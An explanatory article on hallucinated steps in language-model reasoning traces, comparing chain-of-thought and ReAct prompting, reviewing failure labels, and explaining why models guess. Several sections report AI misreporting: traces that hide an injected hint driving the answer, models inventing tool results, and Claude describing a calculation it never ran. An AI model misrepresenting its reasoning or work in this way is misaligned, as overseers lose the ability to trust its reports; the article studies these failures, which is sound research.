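# Hallucinated Reasoning Steps in Language Models Without Step-Level Feedback, and the Effect of Prompting

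## What is a hallucinated reasoning step, and what counts as feedback on a step?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a question takes several steps to answer, people often have the model write out the steps before it gives its answer. The visible text of those steps is called a reasoning trace. A hallucinated step is a line in the trace that contains, for example, a date that appears in no record or a conclusion that does not follow from the lines above it. Such a line can read as fluently as the text around it, and if nothing checks it, the rest of the answer may depend on it.

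Answering the question "Which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*?" requires knowing two dates and comparing them. The question comes from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes it among the worked examples shown to a model. *Arthur's Magazine* was an American literary periodical that ran in Philadelphia from 1844 to 1846, and *First for Women* started in 1989.

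### How a model writes a step

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, write the probability of the *k*-th token of an output as

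P(t_k | prompt, question, t_1, …, t_{k−1}).

Everything to the right of the bar is text: the prompt, the question and whatever the model has already written. No term represents facts about the world. Once the text includes "*Arthur's Magazine* started in 1850", the model conditions every later token on that date, just as it does on the question.

Training shapes these probabilities, so true continuations are often likely. But a likely continuation can still be false, and its probability is a poor guide to whether it is. Wang and colleagues compared traces that PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, had produced for the same question, and found that their probabilities, adjusted for length, were close together. They concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions.

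The answer also depends on the steps before it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried moving the steps to after the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was then about the same as with no steps. Replacing the steps with a row of dots did no better. Since steps help when they come before the answer, a false step there could easily do harm.

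### Invented facts and invalid inferences

Hallucination is generated content that is false or unsupported by the evidence the task allows, but is presented as if it were sound. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, also ties the term to the evidence a task allows. If the task is to answer only from a supplied article about *First for Women*, and the article never mentions *Arthur's Magazine*, then dating *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844 is correct but unsupported. In an open question, failing to find a source for a claim does not make it false, and Yu and colleagues mark such claims as unknown.

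Hallucinated steps can be invented facts or invalid inferences. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), a benchmark for programs that check reasoning, requires a step that brings in knowledge of the world to be attributable to an outside source. "*Arthur's Magazine* started in 1850" is an invented fact because it can't be attributed to one. The benchmark also requires a step that reasons to follow from earlier steps. "1844 comes before 1989, so *First for Women* started first" is an invalid inference because the conclusion doesn't follow, although both dates are right. Fixing an invented fact requires a source, while fixing an invalid inference requires redoing the reasoning.

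A false step propagates when a later step or the answer uses it as a premise. The later step's own reasoning can still be sound. For example, "1850 comes before 1989" is correct arithmetic based on a false premise. Yu and colleagues require this reuse, so an error that appears in the trace but is never used again has not propagated, however long the trace continues.

Researchers differ on which errors count as hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate category, "logic-based" hallucination, for outputs whose inferences are wrong even though their facts may be right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme with six classes, including fabrication, calculation error and inconsistency with the context. Yao and colleagues classified "reasoning error" separately from hallucination. A study that counts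 only invented facts will therefore report a lower hallucination rate than one that also counts bad inferences, even on the same traces.

### Right answers from wrong steps

The trace with 1850 still reaches the right answer, because 1850 is also earlier than 1989. A right answer can come from a sound or an unsound trace, and so can a wrong answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
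| **Sound trace** | 1844 and 1989; 1844 is earlier; answer: *Arthur's Magazine* | 1844 and 1989; 1844 is earlier; answer: *First for Women* |
| **Unsound trace** | 1850 and 1989; 1850 is earlier; answer: *Arthur's Magazine* | 1994 and 1989; 1989 is earlier; answer: *First for Women* |

A response can fall in the top right cell if the model writes good steps and then gives an answer that contradicts them. Strict marking can also put a right answer there if its wording differs from the answer key.

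Scoring only the final answer merges the two cells on the left. The final-answer error rate is the share of questions whose final answer is wrong. Detecting the 1850 case requires the trace error rate, which is the share of correctly answered questions whose trace contains at least one wrong step. In an early count by hand, Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA 137B, another Google model, had answered a GSM8K problem correctly. Two had reached the right number by coincidence, a trace error rate of 4%. Of 50 traces with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct, with only a slip such as a miscalculation or one missing step, and the other 54% had major errors.

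Four per cent is probably low for questions like the one about the magazines, because any start date before 1989 for *Arthur's Magazine* leads to the correct answer, whereas a wrong number in a maths problem usually makes the result wrong. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of ways to grade steps, lists "utility" as one criterion, meaning whether a step contributes to reaching the correct answer. The 1850 step does well by that measure, but it is false, and someone who copies the date into a library catalogue will record the wrong date even though the final answer is correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about teaching, debugging and agents that use tools, where a single bad step can cause problems later even though the answer was right.

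### Unfaithful traces and lies

A trace can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, in which case researchers call it unfaithful. Suppose the prompt contains the hint "the answer is *Arthur's Magazine*", and the model writes out both dates, compares them and gives that answer without mentioning the hint. Every line of the trace is true, but the trace is unfaithful if the hint determined the answer.

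*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments of this sort. In one, the prompt gave a trigonometry problem and added that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal computation showed that it worked backwards from the 4, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to the hinted answer. In tests on two models from early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an injected answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper also describes silent corrections, where a trace contains an error that later steps fix without comment, so a reader who followed the written steps literally would not reach the answer. A silent correction is both a hallucinated step and a sign of unfaithfulness, so the two problems overlap but are not the same.

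Readers cannot tell from the text of a trace alone whether it is faithful. For a chain that runs from a question to one step to a solution, *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) formally distinguishes stepwise reasoning, where the solution depends only on the written step, from skip-step reasoning, where it depends only on the question. Both can produce the same correct text, but editing the trace can distinguish them. If 1844 is changed to 1994 and the model continues from the edited trace, a switch to *First for Women* shows that the answer depended at least partly on the written date.

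A false line is not always deceptive. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. It measures honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing those beliefs with the facts. If a model consistently believes that an event happened in 1850 and the date is wrong, the model is inaccurate but honest when it writes 1850.

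That comparison needs care inside a trace. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) finds the false fact in a failed trace and asks the same model about it in a standalone question. The model often answers correctly. A model could therefore give 1844 when asked directly but write 1850 in the middle of a longer argument, with no sign of intent to mislead. For this reason, Yu and colleagues require evidence of goal-directed concealment, obtained for instance by changing the model's incentives, before they call an error deception.

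Other papers define deception differently. *AI Deception* (2025) replaces intent with a functional test, under which the output must reliably produce a false belief, prompt an action based on that belief, and bring the system an actual or potential gain. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses "deception" broadly enough to cover false claims about the world even without a goal behind them. A single wrong date meets neither the MASK definition nor the functional test, and counts as deception only under this broadest usage.

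### The prompting regimes

Direct answering is the baseline. The prompt asks for the answer and the model writes no steps, so for the magazine question it outputs only a title. The title may be wrong, but there is no step to inspect. A "few-shot" prompt includes a few solved examples, and a "zero-shot" prompt includes none.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write its steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues did this by giving the model examples, usually eight, with solutions written out in full. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", which raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Their method runs the model once to produce the trace, then again with the question, the trace and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". They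 call this second prompt "self-augmented" because it contains the model's own text. The method does not check the trace before the second run.

Least-to-most prompting, introduced by Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divides the work further. The model first breaks the problem into sub-questions and then answers them in order, and each new prompt includes the earlier answers. The magazine question would become two questions about dates and one about order. On a task of joining the last letters of twelve words, an OpenAI model scored 74.0% with this method, compared with 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. Most of the remaining errors were mistakes in joining letters, such as adding "w" to "dte" and getting "dte". Because each answer goes into the next prompt unchanged, a letter dropped early can stay missing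 from the later answers.

Self-consistency samples many traces for one question and takes the most common final answer. With 40 samples, Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on right traces agreeing and wrong ones giving different answers. The vote counts only final answers, so traces that give the year as 1844, 1850 and 1839 all count for *Arthur's Magazine*. When a question has only two possible answers, wrong traces also tend to agree with each other.

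ReAct interleaves reasoning with lookups. The model writes a thought, then an action such as a search for "Arthur's Magazine". A program runs the search and adds the opening sentences of the Wikipedia page to the text before the model writes its next thought. All the other regimes above are usually closed-book, meaning that for facts outside the question, the model has only what it learned in training.

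Thinking mode is a setting in which a reasoning model writes a long trace before answering, without being prompted to. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples of such models. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), they have no obvious difference in structure from earlier chat models but are trained differently. The user may see the whole trace, a summary or neither, and an evaluator who cannot see a step cannot judge whether it is sound.

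### What can tell the model that a step is wrong

Step-level feedback is information about a single step that the model receives before it writes the next one. In training, it can also be a score for each step.

With no feedback, the model goes on to compare 1850 with 1989. In a self-check, the model reviews its own step without new information. It may write 1844 this time, or it may repeat 1850, because the false premise can also affect the check. External feedback comes from outside the model, for example from a search result, a calculator, a program run or a person. Here, a search would return a sentence containing "1844-1846". *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends mechanical checks of this sort, such as verifying arithmetic or replaying tool calls, over judging whether a step looks plausible.

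A learned verifier is a model trained to score reasoning. It gives step-level feedback only if it scores each step rather than the solution as a whole. A verifier without access to sources has to judge the date from its own training, so it may make the same error.

| Regime | Feedback on a step while the model is answering |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | None; there are no written steps |
| Few-shot or zero-shot chain of thought | None |
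| Least-to-most | None; each answer passes on unchecked |
| Self-consistency | None on steps; a vote on final answers |
| Reasoning with lookups | External feedback after each action |
| Thinking mode | Self-checks where the trace contains them; external feedback if the model has tools |

No regime in the table includes a learned verifier by default, though developers can add one wherever there are written steps. Lookups don't provide feedback on every step either. In ReAct, only searches return an observation, so if a thought misreads the Wikipedia sentence, nothing flags the error unless a later search happens to expose it. Even so, when Yao and colleagues labelled samples of failed answers, they attributed 56% of the failures to hallucination with plain chain of thought and 0% with ReAct.

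Scores in training change the model's parameters, but no score is there to stop a false date when a user later asks about the magazines. The effect of these scores also depends on what they measure. DeepSeek-R1's developers relied largely on rewards that a simple rule computes from the outcome. A rule that checks only the final answer gives the trace with 1850 the same reward as the trace with 1844.

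## What did the ReAct study measure with and without lookups?

Yao and colleagues got the figures of 56% and 0% from a 2022 experiment on PaLM-540B. They gave the model HotpotQA questions without the Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. Some prompts had the model answer from memory, and others let it look things up.

### The set-up

The lookup tool had three actions. *Search* took a name and returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that title, or five similar titles if there was no such page. *Lookup* returned the next sentence on that page that contained a given phrase, like Ctrl+F in a browser. *Finish* ended the task with an answer. The tool was deliberately weaker than the best search systems of the time, so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

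The model learned the format from six worked examples in the prompt. The team chose the questions at random from the training set and wrote the solutions by hand. One question is about the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. In the solution, a search for the orogeny and a lookup of "eastern sector" show that this area is the High Plains. A search for the High Plains shows that the name covers two regions, and a search for the American one gives the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

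The team made the other prompts by deleting parts of these solutions. They removed the thoughts to make a prompt with only actions and their results, the actions and results to make a chain-of-thought prompt, and everything except the questions and answers to make a direct-answer prompt.

Using the same six questions throughout was a sensible control, but the deletions also changed what the examples demonstrate. The chain-of-thought version includes the facts that the sector extends into the High Plains and that these rise from 1,800 to 7,000 feet, but it no longer shows that a person looked them up. Some of the ReAct thoughts include a note that a page lacks the needed fact, whereas the chain-of-thought examples contain no expressions of doubt. These examples may have made the model more likely to state facts whether or not it had learned them.

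### How often the answers were right

Yao and colleagues also tested the prompts on FEVER, a set of claims that a model must mark as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. HotpotQA answers counted as correct only if they matched the answer key exactly.

| Method | HotpotQA (% right) | FEVER (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
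| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, falling back to ReAct | 34.2 | **64.6** |
| ReAct, falling back to self-consistency | **35.1** | 62.0 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored two points below chain of thought, a gap small enough to be noise. The study's code page, *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), lists a ReAct score of 29.4% with the same model on 500 random questions, equal to the chain-of-thought score in the table. With 500 questions, chance alone can move a score of this size by about four points either way. Lookups therefore made little difference to how often PaLM was right, and the study is mainly interesting for how PaLM went wrong.

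Lookups are more useful on FEVER because a false claim may differ from a true one by a single detail. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain of thought, the model stated that the film was from 2010 and marked the claim as supported. With ReAct, it found the date 2007 and marked the claim as refuted. With actions but no thoughts, it ran the same search and retrieved the right page, but still marked the claim as supported.

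### What the labels counted

Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from both ReAct and chain of thought, 200 in all, and labelled the traces by hand to see how the methods failed.

| Label | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Among right answers** | | |
| Sound trace and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Hallucinated trace or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Among wrong answers** | | |
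| Hallucinated trace or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Right answer that did not match the key | 29% | 28% |

In the example of a hallucinated failure, the question is what year an organisation in the Bronx first published a certain scientific journal. The model's whole trace rewords the question as a statement ending in 1916, without naming the organisation or the journal. The answer key gives 1909.

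In ReAct's most distinctive failure, the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions until it ran out of steps. The authors counted these loops as reasoning errors. They suspected that the decoding method, which always picked the most probable next token, caused them.

More than a quarter of the answers marked wrong under each method were essentially right. For example, the model named the television series *Psych* where the key had "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama". Counting such answers as right would raise chain of thought's score from 29% to about 49% and ReAct's from 27% to about 48%. Hallucination would then account for 78% of the remaining chain-of-thought failures (56 out of 72). In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (2023), which tested another lookup method, 5 of 20 HotpotQA failures were also right answers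 that strict marking had rejected.

### From a share of failures to a share of answers

People sometimes quote the 56% as though chain-of-thought prompting hallucinated on 56% of questions. It is a share of wrong answers only. The rate over all answers weights each sample by how common that kind of answer was:

hallucination rate = (share right × rate among right) + (share wrong × rate among wrong)

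- Chain of thought: 0.294 × 14% + 0.706 × 56% ≈ 44%
- ReAct: 0.274 × 6% + 0.726 × 0% ≈ 1.6%

Samples of 50 leave a good deal of uncertainty. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a sample. Among failures, it runs from 42% to 69% for chain-of-thought, with 28 hallucinated out of 50, and from 0% to 7% for ReAct, with none out of 50. These ranges are too far apart for sampling luck to explain the difference. The overall chain-of-thought rate could be from about 34% to 54%. ReAct's overall rate stays below 10% even at the upper limits for both right and wrong answers.

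Among the right answers, however, the counts of seven and three traces with errors are too small to separate the methods, since a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about a third of the time. The study therefore gives little evidence on whether lookups reduce the trace error rate.

ReAct's failure percentages of 47, 23 and 29 cannot come from exactly 50 traces, the number described, because each trace would count for two percentage points and all three figures are odd. They would fit 24, 12 and 15 traces out of 51 if the decimals were dropped. The extra trace would hardly change the intervals.

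### How firm is the zero?

The labellers gave each failed trace only one label, so a trace containing an invented fact could still be labelled a reasoning error or a search failure. The 0% figure means that they labelled no ReAct failure as hallucination, though some of those traces may have contained invented facts.

Two of the printed chain-of-thought traces compare dates backwards, but the study labelled them differently. In one, the model dated Vanderbilt University to 1873 and Emory University to 1836, concluded that Vanderbilt came first, and then answered Emory, which is right. In the other, it dated Danny Green's birth to 1987 and James Worthy's to 1961, and concluded that Green was older. The study labelled the first trace as hallucinated and the second as a reasoning error, because it had no separate category for bad reasoning with a right answer.

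The difference between chain-of-thought and ReAct narrows if invalid inferences count as hallucinated steps. Hallucinations and reasoning errors together account for 72% of chain-of-thought failures and 47% of ReAct failures, or about 55% and 36% of all answers. The ReAct figure is an upper limit, because its reasoning errors include loops that repeat an earlier search, and these need not assert anything false. Yao and colleagues call such loops frequent but do not report how many there were, so ReAct's rate under this broader definition could be almost anywhere from 2% to 36% of all answers.

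Another example casts doubt on the finding of zero hallucinations among ReAct's failures. The question asks for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics. Using ReAct, the model searched for the game, then for the psychologist Amos Tversky, and answered "Israeli". The authors treated this as a right answer that didn't match the answer key's wording, "Israel-American". Nothing in the printed search results connects Tversky with the game. The connection may have appeared in steps the example omits. If it did not, the model invented it, and at least one ReAct failure contained a hallucination.

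The ReAct paper does not state how many people labelled the traces, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which method had produced each one. Hiding the method would have been hard, since a ReAct trace is full of searches. Agreement on such material can be low. In *Verify-and-Edit* (2023), two volunteers with a search engine chose the more factual of two traces for each of 50 HotpotQA questions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That task differs from naming the cause of a failure, but both require judging whether the facts in a trace are correct.

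### Did checking the steps cause the difference?

ReAct hallucinated less, but the experiment cannot show whether this was because Wikipedia corrected the model's reasoning steps. The lookups gave the model new facts as well as a chance to check old ones. For example, if a retrieved passage contains "1844-1846", the model can copy the date without correcting an earlier error.

The ReAct format also gave the model other ways to fail. A chain-of-thought trace nearly always ends in an answer, so a model that lacks a fact has to supply something. With ReAct, the model could search again, and it could reach the seven-step limit on a HotpotQA question without answering. Some questions on which it would otherwise have invented a fact probably ended in loops or failed searches. This may well be better for a user, but it is closer to declining to answer than to correcting the error.

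The model also sometimes relied on memory after a search failed. When asked whether the board game *San Marco* or *About Time* came out first, it found a district of Venice for *San Marco* and no page for *About Time*. It then wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film and concluded that *San Marco* came out first. The answer matched the key, but the authors labelled the trace as hallucinated.

A better test would include a condition in which the model receives documents once, at the start, as *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) did. The researchers tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with no documents, with one search using the question, and with a new search after each sentence of reasoning. They read the reasoning for 40 questions from each of four datasets and counted the traces with at least one false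 fact. Traces written without documents had the most errors. Searching after each sentence produced half as many faulty traces as a single search on HotpotQA, and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar dataset.

One example question asks which 1935 MGM musical featured the tap-dancing soloist of *My Feet Keep Dancing*. Without documents, the model wrongly identified the dancer as Eleanor Powell in its first sentence, then named one of Powell's films. With repeated searches, it identified the dancer as Fayard Nicholas and from there found the right musical.

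This result supports the finding that lookups reduce invented facts, and it shows that repeated lookups do better than one. It does not isolate the effect of checking, because the researchers marked fresh traces that the model wrote from the collected paragraphs after the searches had finished. The gain therefore came from better documents. On HotpotQA, repeated searching raised the share of relevant paragraphs found by 11.3 percentage points.

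### Combining memory and search

Yao and colleagues thought the two methods had complementary weaknesses, and tried two ways of switching between them, neither of which requires the right answer.

The first method starts with ReAct and switches to self-consistency if the model has not answered after seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on FEVER. It had the best score on HotpotQA, 35.1%. Running out of steps is an easy failure to detect, and since memory alone did about as well as search on this dataset, a vote among closed-book traces could answer some of those questions correctly.

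The second hybrid starts with self-consistency and switches to ReAct when the most common answer gets fewer than half the votes, which means ten or fewer with 21 samples. Scattered answers suggest that the model does not know, so the method searches when lookups are most likely to help. It scored 64.6% on FEVER, the best result there, compared with 60.4% for self-consistency alone. Both hybrids matched the accuracy of 21-sample self-consistency with only three to five samples.

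The gain on HotpotQA was only 1.7 points over self-consistency, although the hybrids stayed ahead across different numbers of samples. Both hybrids can still let hallucinations through. When search cannot settle a question, the first method falls back on the prompting style that had produced most of the hallucinations. The second accepts a false date without a search if most of the samples agree on it. The authors did not label traces from either hybrid, so the higher scores show that the answers improved but not whether the steps were sounder.

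They also fine-tuned two smaller versions of PaLM, training each on 3,000 traces with correct final answers. ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods when these models were only prompted, but the best after fine-tuning. The 62-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct traces beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. They argue that training on closed-book traces teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them hallucinated, while training on ReAct traces teaches it to look facts up. They selected traces by final answer alone, so at the rates in the labelled sample, about 180 of the 3,000 ReAct traces and 420 of the 3,000 chain-of-thought traces would have contained a hallucination.

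### Do the written thoughts matter?

Later critics argued that the written thoughts in ReAct contribute little to its performance. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, rewrote the example solutions for AlfWorld, a text game about household chores that the 2022 study also used. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) extended the work in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* They moved all the thoughts to the start, replaced them with an empty phrase about taking a deep breath, or used examples of a different chore.

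| Success in AlfWorld (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions without thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Empty thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Examples of a different chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

For the three OpenAI models, thoughts at the start worked better than thoughts spread among the actions. GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts at all. Changing the chore in the examples made every model perform much worse. Bhambri and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly imitating examples that closely resembled the task. They also found that 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took immediately after a thought were invalid, which suggests that writing a plan did not ensure the model could carry it out.

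Not all the results fit that conclusion. Of these five prompts, ordinary ReAct worked best for Claude 3 Opus, whose score fell by nearly half when the thoughts were empty. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games each, so differences of ten points mean little. GPT-4o scored zero under every prompt because it added explanations to its actions that the game could not read. In the 2022 study, Yao and colleagues turned one failing game into a success by deleting a hallucinated sentence from a thought and adding hints to a later one. The hints may account for much of the improvement, but the content of the thoughts did make a difference in that game.

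The critique bears only indirectly on hallucination in question answering because it covers AlfWorld and WebShop, a shopping simulation, but not HotpotQA, and the models received observations after their actions under every prompt. If anything, it gives more reason to attribute the low hallucination rate to the observations. The 2022 scores also suggest this, since removing the thoughts lowered the HotpotQA score by only 1.7 points.

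### Later attempts to label the failures

Google has since retired PaLM, so the study can no longer be repeated exactly. Nobody appears to have published the same failure labelling for models from 2025 or 2026. Several studies have sorted the failures of newer systems with lookups, but their categories differ too much from the ReAct study's to update its 0% figure.

The closest study is *TreeRare* (2025), which tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. Its HotpotQA accuracy pattern resembles the ReAct study's, with DeepSeek-V3 scoring 50.3% using ReAct and 53.3% using chain of thought with examples. On 2WikiMultihopQA, ReAct scored 67.3% and chain of thought 52.6%. However, the chain-of-thought prompts seem to have included retrieved documents, so this was probably not a comparison with closed-book answering. The researchers also sorted a sample of ReAct outputs by hand and found many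 retrieval errors. They had no category for hallucination, so they may have counted an invented fact that led to a useless search as a retrieval error.

In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, the researchers attributed 13 of the 20 HotpotQA failures to retrieval. In ten of those 13, completely wrong reasoning in the model's first draft had misled the next search. A table of final causes would list these ten as search failures, although they began with a bad reasoning step.

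The mix of errors differs on other tasks. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), reasoning accounted for 45% of ReAct's errors and data problems for 35%. *InteractComp* (2025) gave search agents ambiguous questions and let them ask for clarification. Answering after too little interaction accounted for 70.5% of GPT-5's failures, and settling on the wrong candidate accounted for 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Either kind of failure might include invented facts, but the categories do not separate them. *ReflAct* (2025) reports a hallucination rate for ReAct, but it counts actions that fail in text games, such as trying to pick up an object that isn't there.

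In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a model judge receives a timeline of the unsupported claims and actions in a research agent's work and looks for the earliest uncorrected error that led to the wrong answer. The timeline can therefore include several hallucinations even when the final failure has another cause. The 2022 table could not show this because it gave each trace only one label.

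Newer models can also make up lookup results. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) ran eight models with ReAct prompts. On a test of calling tools with the right parameters, DeepSeek-R1 and a thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 16%, compared with 89% for GPT-4o. Their outputs suggested that the two models scored low because they tended to make up a result and continue when no real one was available.

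## Why does a model write a false step, and why does it build on it?

Models that make up missing tool results could instead stop, or write that they do not know. Models also invent answers when no tool is involved. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

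### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, developers fit a "base model" to a very large collection of text. They then adjust it in post-training, often to make it more accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the collection were true.

Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. It must have seen the date, and many dates are rare. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already applied to this problem Alan Turing's rule for estimating the chance that the next item observed will be new. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species logged only once, the next bird has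 about a 20% chance of belonging to an unlogged species.

Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model never saw. Each has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so a model that states a date will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

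error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, 2/*m* is about half a percentage point. The next term is about 12 points with a million training examples and 1.5 points with a hundred million, so the floor comes close to 20% only with a lot of data.

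The proof turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. It then tests the classifier on an equal mix of valid and false statements. Apart from small corrections, the rate at which the model writes false statements is at least twice the classifier's error rate. When nothing distinguishes the true dates from the false ones, the classifier does little better than chance, so the model must often write false ones.

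The bound applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, but an uncalibrated system can hallucinate less often than the bound. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a table of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable in post-trained models, which are the ones most people use.

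A question that needs several rare facts gives the model several chances to fail. If the starting dates of magazines were as rare as those birthdays and the model always stated a date, a question about two magazines would get at least one false date about 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). Writing out the steps cannot supply a date the model never saw, but it does help when the model has the information and processes it badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. One difficulty is that models receive the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D.

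### Why a guess beats a blank

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

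They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while a model that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

The same incentive can apply within a trace if only the final answer is scored. A model scores nothing if it writes that it does not know when *Arthur's Magazine* started, and stops there, but it gets the full point if it writes 1850 and carries on. Even a blind guess between two magazines is right half the time.

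Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best policy under this scoring, but they do not measure how much the scoring has shaped any particular model. In their review, Yu and colleagues consider the hypothesis that rewards favour answering and grade it a "supported synthesis", meaning that several compatible findings back it. The decisive experiment, which would train copies of one base model that differ only in their randomly assigned rewards, is still missing.

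### Familiar names and invented calculations

Post-trained models do sometimes decline to answer, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) and altered them to see how the output changed. They found a circuit, active by default, that makes the model say it has too little information. When a question names someone famous, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. For an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features artificially, the model quite consistently wrote that Batkin plays chess.

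This can also happen without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, recognition may still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer. The model could invent a starting date for *Arthur's Magazine* in the same way, if it recognises the title but has no information about the date.

According to the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The post adds an Arabic example in which the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the features still had its usual effect in this example, which suggests that they track familiarity rather than accuracy.

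A model can also describe work in its trace that it never did. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one in its internal activity. For the square root of 0.64, they did find the intermediate step, the square root of 64. They may have missed a calculation in the cosine case, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. People also needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, so in March 2025 the method could not yet handle the long traces of reasoning models.

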